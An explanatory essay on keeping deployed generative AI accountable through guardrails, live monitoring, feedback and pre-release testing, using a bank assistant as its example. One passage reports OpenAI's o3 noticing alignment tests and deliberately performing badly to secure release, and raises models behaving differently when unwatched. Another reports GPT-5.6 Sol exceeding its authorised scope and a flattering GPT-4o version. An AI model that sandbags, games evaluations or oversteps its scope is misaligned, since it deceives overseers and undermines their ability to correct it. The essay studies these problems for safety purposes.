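# Guardrails and feedback loops in the accountability of deployed generative AI

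## Accountability, guardrails and feedback in a running system

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code and other content on request. The most familiar are chatbots and assistants, which companies build around a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Developers test these models before release, but users then send requests that no tester thought of, and companies keep changing parts of the system, so they also have to check it while it runs. They install guardrails, which can stop or alter a single request, answer or action. They record live traffic, the real requests and answers that pass through the system, and search it for failures. They also gather complaints, ratings and expert opinions and revise the system in response. These measures help keep failures rare. They should also ensure that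 somebody answers for the failures that still happen. Filters alone don't ensure this, since a company can have excellent ones and still leave an injured customer with nobody to complain to.

### The model and the system around it

Much of what a user experiences as "the AI" lies outside the model. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found no clear and consistent use of "AI model" and "AI system", and proposed their own definitions. They define a model as trained parameters (the weights, or numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these to any other components.

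The test is easy to apply in most cases. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the software sends to the model with each conversation, contains no trained parameters, so it belongs to the surrounding system. The same goes for a database from which the software fetches documents and for the tools that let an assistant look up an account or fill in a form. Filters are harder to classify. A list of banned words is ordinary software, but a filter trained on examples has parameters, and Sun and colleagues count it as part of a model only in some cases.

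In the AlienChat dispute in China, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of an application for producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour. Safety engineering also supports looking at the whole system. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) draw on it to argue that testing components one by one is not enough, because who uses a system, and for what, helps determine whether a capability does harm.

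The assembly also keeps changing. The developer, which builds the model, may update its weights after release, while the deployer, which puts the model to use in a product, edits the instructions and the documents. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, points out that a regulator may therefore inspect one system and find a different one running the following week.

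### One request to a bank's assistant

Suppose a customer uses the chat window in a bank's app to request a refund of a fee on an overseas transfer. The bank is the deployer, and the model's developer is often another company. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), which member banks drew up from experience with more than thirty uses of generative AI, contains controls for most of the steps that follow.

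First, an input check screens the message and can reject it, replace some of its words or have another language model rephrase it. The bank can make its first record at this stage, with the original message, the time and the result of the check.

The software then assembles the model's input, which consists of the standing instructions, the conversation so far and some passages about transfer fees from a store of the bank's documents. One bank in a trial programme of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, filled its store using a program that automatically followed every link on the bank's public website and copied the contents, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. Such a program would also copy an out-of-date fee table that nobody had taken down. The log should therefore record the passages and their versions, because a wrong answer may come from a wrong page and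 have little to do with the model.

The model now drafts a reply or a call to a tool, such as one that opens a refund claim. A guardrail can hold the call until an employee approves it. The Association of Banks in Singapore proposes matching human supervision to the stakes. It suggests that periodic checks may be enough for an assistant that directs people to forms, while the approval of reimbursements may need a person's attention throughout.

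If the draft is a reply, an output check compares it with the retrieved passages. In a medical example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, a collection of guidelines supports three of the four claims in an answer, for a score of 0.75. This is below the threshold of 0.85, so the system sends the answer to a reviewer. Setting the threshold is a judgment about how to weigh false alarms against missed errors, not a mathematical result, so Chaturvedi and colleagues treat it as a matter of accountability that needs a written justification.

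The customer then receives an answer, perhaps with links to its sources and a button for rating it. The log now contains the whole exchange. Later an employee may read it as part of a random sample, pass it to a more senior reviewer and contact the customer with a correction. If the sample contains too many bad answers, the bank can go back to an older version of the model or to having employees answer customers.

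### What accountability requires

Every stage of that route provides a check, a record or a human judgement, but none of them yet establishes whether the bank is accountable. Much of the literature on AI takes its definition of accountability from public administration, particularly from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European Union institutions. Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a journalist, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

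Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions, and some consider reporting, justification and debate enough. Bovens argues that it does, because the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Sanctions need not follow in every case, and a body other than the one that hears the account may impose them. Bovens prefers the looser word "consequences" because it includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people.

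By this standard a filter is not accountable to anybody, because a customer whose message it blocks cannot ask it why. Somebody at the bank chose the rule, and accountability begins when the customer, or a supervisor, can get an explanation from the bank and act on a bad one. A dashboard comes closer, since account-giving starts with information. But Bovens denies that transparency alone is enough, because openness does not necessarily bring scrutiny by any specific forum. If the head of customer service reads the dashboard every Monday, can demand reasons for a rise in wrong answers and can take the product away from the team that runs it, the team is accountable to the head of customer service, but the customer with the disputed fee has no part in the arrangement.

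For now, the actor has to be a person or an organisation, not the AI itself. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a very similar definition and concludes that in too many cases we can neither question today's AI nor discuss its actions with it, let alone sanction it. A chatbot will generate an explanation on request, but it cannot meaningfully be fined or dismissed. In non-binding guidelines reported by Xinmei Shen in the *South China Morning Post*, Hong Kong's banking regulator wrote that company boards and senior management should "remain accountable for all the GenAI-driven decisions and processes".

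Once the actor has been named, accountability still requires a forum and consequences. The Association of Banks in Singapore lists the absence of both among the main risks of generative AI: people affected by a harmful answer may have no way to seek recourse, and the system's developers and owners may face no consequences. Consequences can also come from outside the business. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

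A forum needs material before it can question anyone, and logs provide some of it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system, which describe what it did, and records about it, such as risk assessments and validation criteria. Software can write much of the log automatically, but the reasons behind a decision are recorded only if a person enters them. In the bank's case, the log could show that an answer scored 0.9 and went out to the customer, but not why the bank had set the threshold at 0.85.

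### Two ways for a guardrail to be wrong

A guardrail, in the narrow sense, is a check outside the model's own training that can block, change or escalate something while the system runs. The Singapore banks also count staff training and governance committees as guardrails. Each guardrail has a written policy for what it should allow and forbid. Comparing the policy with the guardrail's decision gives four outcomes. The table shows the count for each on an imaginary day when 1,000 messages reach the bank's input check and the policy forbids 50 of them.

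| | Guardrail lets it through | Guardrail blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy allows the message** | Correct allow: 931 | False block: 19 |
| **Policy forbids the message** | False allow: 5 | Correct block: 45 |

The false-block rate is the share of legitimate items that the guardrail blocks, here 19 out of 950, or 2 percent. The false-allow rate is the share of forbidden items that it lets through, here 5 out of 50, or 10 percent. Merging the two rates is a bad idea because they have different denominators and the errors harm different people. A manager could truthfully report that the guardrail was right 97.6 percent of the time, but that figure alone would not show that one forbidden item in ten got through.

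Many filters calculate a score and block whatever exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more forbidden messages but also causes more false blocks. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, find this trade-off in the moderation filters that companies wrap around their models, which tend either to miss harmful content or to refuse harmless requests. Some messages fit neither column of the table, such as those the guardrail rewrites or passes to an employee, so whoever does the counting has to decide beforehand where to put them.

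### Observing, intervening and changing

Guardrails intervene in individual cases, monitoring observes many cases, and feedback changes the system so that it handles later cases differently. A report from the US standards institute NIST uses "monitoring" for any type of measurement of a system in use. The same software often performs more than one of these functions. For example, a guardrail that logs its decisions also produces data for monitoring. But one function can fail while the others still work.

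In the earlier example, the assistant retrieves the page with the out-of-date fee table and wrongly tells customers that small transfers abroad are free. The answer matches the page, so the output check passes it and no guardrail fires. The bank learns of the error when an employee reads a sample of the log or a customer complains, but the next customer still gets the wrong answer. The feedback loop is complete only when the bank has deleted the page, added a question about the fee to its tests and counted the wrong answers again.

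A customer can report an error to the bank, and a court can demand an explanation, even if the bank's own staff noticed nothing. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that answerability presupposes detection, because nobody can require an organisation to explain an error it has no means of identifying. However, a bank that never looked for errors will have very little information with which to explain them.

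### From software operations to free-form answers

Developers were monitoring software after release before language models existed. According to the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), software developers were converging by 2008 on DevOps, which joins development to operations and builds automated tests into the whole process. Its practitioners watch for crashes, slow responses and failed transactions. Teams that ran machine-learning systems later adapted the approach under the name MLOps. They also had to watch for drift, a change over time in the users, the inputs, the model or its surroundings that makes earlier measurements unreliable. Their systems mostly produced numbers or labels, which people could often check afterwards. For example, a fraud model marks a payment as suspicious or not, and in many cases the bank eventually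 learns whether the payment was fraudulent.

Firms now offer "LLMOps" for language models and "AgentOps" for the agents built on them, but Rao and colleagues judge that the inherited tools cover only a small part of what advanced systems need. One difficulty is that a free-prose reply has no single correct version. Two answers to the question about the fee can both be fine even if every sentence differs, and the same model may respond differently to identical input.

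When engineers have no correct answer to check a reply against, they can use partial substitutes. One is to draw several replies to the same question and group them by meaning. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, ten replies fall into groups of seven, two and one. The spread, measured as entropy, is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80; it would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.3 if no two did. A wide spread suggests that the model has no firm basis for its answer. This method misses any error that the model makes consistently. Comparing the replies with reference documents can catch such an error if the documents are right. Neither method would catch the error from the old fee table, because the model will probably give the wrong fee in all ten replies and the table will match them.

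Some uses have no reference document. Ramnauth and colleagues worked on systems for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming conflicts in schools, where people judge behaviour by social norms and over a whole conversation. In these settings, a system can gradually start giving advice it should not give, even though each reply looks acceptable on its own.

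## Why a score before release cannot replace monitoring

Before releasing a model, its developer tests it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. A bank choosing a model for its assistant will look at these scores and probably run its own tests. The argument for measuring again after release has several parts: a model's answers vary between runs, test prompts differ from real ones, an average can hide rare or concentrated harm, testers look only for failures someone has thought of, the system and its users change, and a model may recognise a test. A developer can address some of these problems by testing more before release.

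### Answers that vary between runs

A language model normally picks each piece of text at random from the likely continuations, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. The same request can therefore get a refusal one time and an answer the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received different labels in different runs.

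That overstates the problem for a company that runs its product at a single temperature. At temperature 0, which removes the deliberate randomness, the figure was 5 to 12 percent, and inconsistent labelling accounted for some of that. All four models were also small, so the rates may not apply to the largest ones.

Variation is a weak argument against testing before release, because a tester can run each prompt many times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) first gave about 90 prompts to several models three times each, much as ordinary benchmarks do, and then sampled the same prompts repeatedly at several temperatures. Models with similar scores in the short test had quite different failure rates in the long one. The difference matters because the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number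 of times the question is asked. If a model fails once in 1,000 runs on a question that customers ask 50,000 times a month, the bank should expect about 50 failures a month.

### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Suppose the bank runs n independent tests, each with the same unknown probability p of failure, and sees no failures. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the largest value at which this result would have at least a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves the general version, which allows for any number of failures. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

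| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the tests cannot exclude in 100 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

The bound does not predict the true failure rate, which may be zero. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that 10,000 tests will all come out clean, but the failure will still occur about 1,000 times in 100 million messages.

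Many safety tests are too small to estimate a failure rate precisely. For one of the models in *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters found 3 failures in 90 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.69 and 9.43 percent. Failures can also be much rarer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of how often a well-trained model might produce an unsafe output. Ruling out a higher rate than that would take about 3 million tests with no unsafe outputs.

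The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the bank's 10,000 tests are 100 prompts run 100 times each, and failure depends mostly on the prompt, they provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the bound is nearer 3 percent. Broadwater treats repeated runs as independent for convenience, but warns that the resulting estimates may look more certain than they are.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes a cleverer approach than adding more tests. The paper notes that evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. Instead of recording only whether a reply was harmful, it estimates each query's probability of producing a harmful reply, which can be above zero even when the model nearly always refuses. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of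 queries rises, so the method transforms them logarithmically, fits a line to the ten highest and extends it. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method can therefore estimate risk from a test with no visible failures, but like the 3/n bound, it assumes that the test queries and the live ones come from the same population.

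### When the test prompts are the wrong ones

Suppose 2 percent of customers' messages include a photograph of a bank statement, and the bank's 10,000 test prompts contained only text. The overall failure rate is 0.98 times the rate for text plus 0.02 times the rate for photographs. The clean tests limit the text rate to 0.03 percent, but the photograph rate could be anything up to 100 percent. The upper bound for the whole system is therefore about 2 percent, or 2 million failures in 100 million messages. If the assistant misreads one photograph in twenty, it will fail on 0.1 percent of all messages, more than three times the 0.03 percent limit calculated from the tests. Testing a million more text prompts would lower that limit but would not measure how often the assistant misreads photographs.

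A test before release can also overstate how often a system fails. Testers often choose hostile or difficult prompts, and the failure rate on those is usually higher than ordinary customers would see. In either case, the test does not measure the failure's prevalence, meaning how often it occurs in live traffic.

A benchmark may also fail to measure what it is named for. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines it in a systematic review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks. If a test of "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests, for example, that a model could write working code, and so pass a test of whether the code works, while users frequently misunderstand and misapply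 it. The paper also cites a finding that, by December 2023, less than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

The strongest argument for monitoring is that use may change after release, because running more of the same tests does not help with that. A developer can narrow the gap between tests and real use by taking test prompts from past conversations, but recent traffic may still not resemble what comes next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) lists new applications, world events, newly connected tools and seasonal habits as reasons.

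### What a single ranking leaves out

Artificial Analysis compares models on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On the company's test of factual knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of responding that it did not know.

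The index's weights explain how both results can be true. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the guess rate makes up 5 percent of the index, so a model that always guesses loses at most 5 points to one that never does. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives a guess rate of 11 percent for Google's model. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 48 percentage points higher, but this lowers its score by only 2.4 points relative to Gemini 4 Carbon, which it still overtook. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 5 points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, although its guess rate was 9 percentage points higher.

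For a bank, the most important number could be the guess rate, which measures how often a model that lacks the correct answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the remaining questions, or about 5 percent of the total, and declined the rest. A model with the same accuracy but a guess rate of 59 percent would give wrong answers to about 25 percent of all questions. An employee loses a few minutes if an assistant says it does not know a fee, but the customer may lose money if it guesses. The bank's own rates would differ, since the models take this test without documents to consult.

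Users may also care about qualities that the index barely measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on the model and complains that it has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but OpenAI's chief executive also conceded that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

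Averages also hide how severe failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files as equal failures. The paper calculates a safety score for agents from the probability of a violation and its expected severity. It leaves this score out of its overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would otherwise look good.

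Harm can also fall on a small group. If 1 percent of the bank's customers write in a language that the assistant handles badly, and it gives wrong answers to 30 percent of their questions, those errors add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate. The bank could partly solve this by testing each group separately before release, but it would then have fewer tests for each group. Dividing 10,000 tests without an error among 50 groups leaves 200 for each, so the upper bound on any one group's error rate is 1.5 percent.

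### Failures that nobody listed, and tests that a model recognises

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI built the test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a sensible response, but the test came too late to help prevent that incident.

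If monitoring only means software searching the logs for a fixed list of failures, it will miss failures that aren't on the list, much as a score before release does. Monitoring's advantage over the score is that it can also include complaints from customers, who report problems nobody thought to list.

Updates can introduce failures too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. An update can also raise a model's overall score while making it worse at a particular task. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, gained 2 points on the Intelligence Index over its predecessor but dropped 14 points on a test of answering questions about code, because it more often left out key facts. A deployer can catch this kind of change by repeating its old tests on the new version, but those tests won't cover new tasks that customers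 may start using the assistant for.

More testing also does not solve the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, discusses this problem. OpenAI's o3 model occasionally wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment, and this affected how often it misbehaved. The effect can also lower the score. In one scenario, the model learned that performing well would prevent its release, and in some runs it deliberately performed badly.

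Monitoring has this problem too. If a model behaves well only because it expects to be watched, it may misbehave where it concludes that the company keeps no logs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also worry that if a company turns the misbehaviour it catches into new tests and trains against them, the misbehaviour that remains may be the kind that monitoring misses.

### Lessons from medicines, cars and aircraft

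Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from older fields of safety engineering: measurements should track real-world performance, people should keep refining them, and the institutions that do the measuring need funding.

Medicine shows why evidence is needed from both before and after approval. Drug companies test products in stages before release, but some side effects appear only in wider use, especially in groups the trials barely covered. Reports to VAERS, a US database of adverse events after vaccination, helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle. The discovery led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17.

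The 3/n bound helps explain how a careful trial can miss such an effect. If 20,000 people received a vaccine in a trial and none developed the condition, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700. If only 1,000 of them were teenage boys, the bound for that group would be about 1 in 330.

Findings from use can also improve the next trials. Reports to a US database on medical devices revealed failures that varied by race, and health officials responded with guidance on whom to include in earlier testing. In the car industry, the focus of safety efforts also changed. They first concentrated on bad driving, with driver education and laws against drunk driving. As accidents kept rising, attention turned to how well the car protected people in a crash, and European rules later covered pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues credit the US road safety agency with monitoring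 that led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s.

The comparison with medicine has limits. A vaccine has a specified use and a fixed composition, but people use a general chatbot for almost anything, and its developer can change it overnight. Myocarditis also sends people to a doctor, who may file a report, while a customer who pays the wrong fee on a chatbot's advice may never find out.

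### The case for testing first

Monitoring finds harm after it has begun. That is tolerable when a bank can refund a fee, but not when a model helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. It would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million conversations, yet it would happen about ten times in 100 million real ones, so the paper recommends separate tests for such risks.

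These tests do not need representative prompts. To show that a model can write a working cyberattack, a tester has to succeed only once, however unusual the prompt. According to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), OpenAI announced two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own safety framework. Nobody had to wait for an attack to discover this capability. Weidinger and colleagues note that early discovery is also cheaper. For some releases, only early discovery helps, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can neither monitor the copies nor recall them.

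Still, a test without failures is weak evidence against a very rare catastrophe. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this through testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The regulators also rely on design requirements, such as that flight-critical software behave the same way every time. It is much harder to argue from design that a language model is safe, because its output varies and its uses are open-ended.

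Restricting access can limit the damage when neither method provides enough assurance. Google at first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cyber defenders (Levytam, 2026, *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*). A limited release also produces some live traffic before the general public gets access, although professional defenders are hardly representative of later users.

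Testing before release is the right way to find out whether a system can do something dangerous, or whether a new version does worse than the old one on known cases. Only evidence from live use can show how often the system fails customers, which customers it fails and whether the rate is rising. For example, a bank deciding whether to let its assistant pay refunds without approval should test the assistant before release, but it has to review last month's conversations to find out how many customers were given the wrong fee that month.

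## Guardrail layers between the user and the model

Before the bank's assistant answers a question or pays a refund, the request can pass through six layers of protection. All are guardrails except the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests. The table lists them in their usual order.

| Layer | Input | Decision | Possible actions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits and fixed rules | The user's account and the raw message | Does this user have permission, and does the text match a listed pattern? | Block, warn, mask words | Harmless text matches the pattern |
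| Input classifier | The message and the conversation so far | Does the request break the policy? | Block, escalate, switch to a weaker model | The harm appears only in the answer |
| The model's trained refusals | Everything the software sends to the model | Should the model help? | Refuse, ask a question, help in part | The model answers an ambiguous request badly |
| Check on retrieved material | Documents, files and search results | May the model use this passage? | Drop it, mask part of it | The passage is wrong but breaks no rule |
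| Output classifier | The draft reply, preferably with the request | Does the reply break the policy? | Stop, rewrite, send to a reviewer | The user has already read the first half |
| Permission check | The tool, the details of the call and the context | May this action go ahead? | Allow, warn, ask for approval, block | The action is normally fine but wrong in this case |

The order can vary. The bank's software fetches documents before it calls the model, but a model that runs its own searches receives documents partway through its work. Some checks also run simultaneously to shorten the wait. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, has had an engine for running input and output checks in parallel since version 0.21, according to the company's *Release Notes*. Large developers also combine several kinds of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model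 training, blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's methods.

### What each layer can catch

Access limits depend on who is asking. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets security professionals with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for looser restrictions and has a similar programme for life scientists, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A simple version for the bank could be to discuss an account only with its logged-in owner.

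Fixed rules match patterns in the text. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a product manual, includes a sample rule that blocks every message containing the word "password", "secret" or "token". A bank that copied this rule would block messages from customers asking for help with a forgotten password. Another sample rule blocks personal names, so it rejects "My name is John Smith".

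Such rules work much better on data with a fixed format, such as card numbers. In *SafeGPT*, Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that stops employees from pasting confidential data into chatbots. It caught 70 percent of the leaks in an artificial set of personal data, but only 15 percent after they removed the pattern matching. In another test, where the meaning of the text mattered, patterns alone caught none of the violations. The false-block rate is below 12 percent in the paper's summary but 78.6 percent for business scenarios in its results table, so the system is hardly ready for office use. Its range of actions is still sensible, since it blocks the most dangerous items, asks the user to confirm doubtful ones and replaces minor ones with placeholders.

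An input classifier estimates whether a request breaks the policy. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web pages and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. For most flagged requests, the system switches to a less capable model and tells the user. If the user has turned switching off, it pauses the conversation instead. It blocks a few kinds of request. Anthropic uses much the same arrangement for its Fable models.

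Switching to a weaker model makes a false block less disruptive, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic relied on this when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It later rewrote the policy to exempt a wider range of harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's own tests.

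The model itself may then refuse the request. Trained refusals work best on requests that look harmful. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) scored 4,276 answers from four models on eight qualities, including safety, reliability and privacy. Borderline prompts produced more poor answers than openly hostile ones, which the models tended to refuse. A deployer also has little control over this layer, because only the developer can retrain a closed model.

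NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* describes a guardrail that checks the documents a system fetches and can reject a passage, or mask sensitive parts of it, before the model uses it. The bank's out-of-date fee table would pass because it contains nothing sensitive or offensive. The guardrail would catch it only if someone had thought to write a rule about the age of pages.

Output checks have a timing problem, because chat applications usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. During testing, a mistake in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. A test of the classifier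 alone would have missed this fault, because the classifier had worked correctly.

The last guardrail checks a tool call before it runs. Verma and colleagues ran 400 scenarios on each of the four models. Without a guardrail, 10.6 percent of the runs ended in an unsafe action. With a guardrail that examined each proposed call and let the model revise a blocked plan, 7.1 percent did, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. The rate was 7.7 percent when the guardrail examined the call but allowed no revision, and 8.1 percent when it examined only the text. The experiment was too small to show whether these last two guardrails differed in effectiveness.

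Better answers did not always come with safer actions. GPT-5.3 gave fewer poor answers than GPT-5.2 but took unsafe actions about twice as often, in 16.8 percent of runs compared with 8.0 percent. In system administration, 16.5 percent of runs were still unsafe with every check in place. For something like a refund, where the bank can state the limits exactly, I expect a fixed cap on the amount to be more reliable than using a model to evaluate the call.

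### Rules, classifiers, written policies and probes

The layers sit in different places, but most use one of four techniques. Fixed rules are the fastest and the easiest to explain to a customer. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise a forbidden request phrased in words that nobody listed. However, part of its policy is encoded in its weights, where it is hard to inspect, and changing the policy usually means collecting new examples and retraining.

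Several small classifiers of this type are in use in late 2026. *Qwen3Guard* covers 119 languages and sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. In June, NVIDIA released a classifier with 4 billion parameters that handles images as well as text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports that the classifier flagged 3 percent, 6 percent and 0.1 percent of the material in three collections that NVIDIA assumed to be harmless. The 6 percent rate was for DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, so it should concern a bank whose customers send in photographs of their statements.

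The third technique is to have a general language model check messages against the written policy. Red Hat's sample policy has ten rules, including that messages should not contain code or abusive language, and the model has to answer yes or no. The bank could change such a policy in an afternoon, but every check requires another call to a language model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a reasoning model with a written policy when harms change quickly, cases are subtle, examples are scarce and speed matters less.

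These models are far from perfect at applying rules. In OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger version got every label right for 46.3 percent of items when it had to apply several policies at once, compared with 43.2 percent for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. The scoring is strict because one wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each policy would get every label right for only about 47 percent of items (0.86⁵).

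Newer classifiers combine the second and third techniques. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a model with 3 billion parameters that receives the policy as a question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. It computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", then converts them into a score between 0 and 1. Mistral trained it partly on similar texts that break one policy but not a closely related one, so that it would learn to apply policies that weren't in its training data. NVIDIA's classifier also accepts custom policies and can write out its reasoning first, but the reasoning doesn't reliably help. On one benchmark, it raised the score for tax policies from 0.86 to 0.89 but lowered the one for safety from 0.91 to 0.86.

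### How a linear probe works

The fourth technique uses the model's own calculations. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the basic formula:

p(y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

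- x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens of the exchange so far, and t is the position of the latest one.
- y = 1 means that the exchange as a whole contains harmful content, so p is the estimated probability of that.
- ψₜ is the list of activations at token t. The best version joined the activations from all the layers.
- W is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns from labelled exchanges. Wᵀψₜ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.
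- b is a learned constant that moves the total up or down.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of −4 gives about 0.02, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88.

Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must make an estimate at every token. A harmful and a harmless exchange may start with the same words, and ordinary training would push the estimate for that shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues gave little weight to tokens with low scores so that the probe could treat a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the totals over 16 tokens to prevent a single odd token from causing an alarm. The probe worked best with both changes.

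A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. The paper estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, so a bank that rents a closed model over the internet cannot add one. The probe in the paper also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

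### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its guardrails against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues started with a written policy, called a constitution. In their example, it allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. They used language models to generate training examples from the policy, then trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The 2025 version increased computation by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 380,000 more refusals per 100 million requests.

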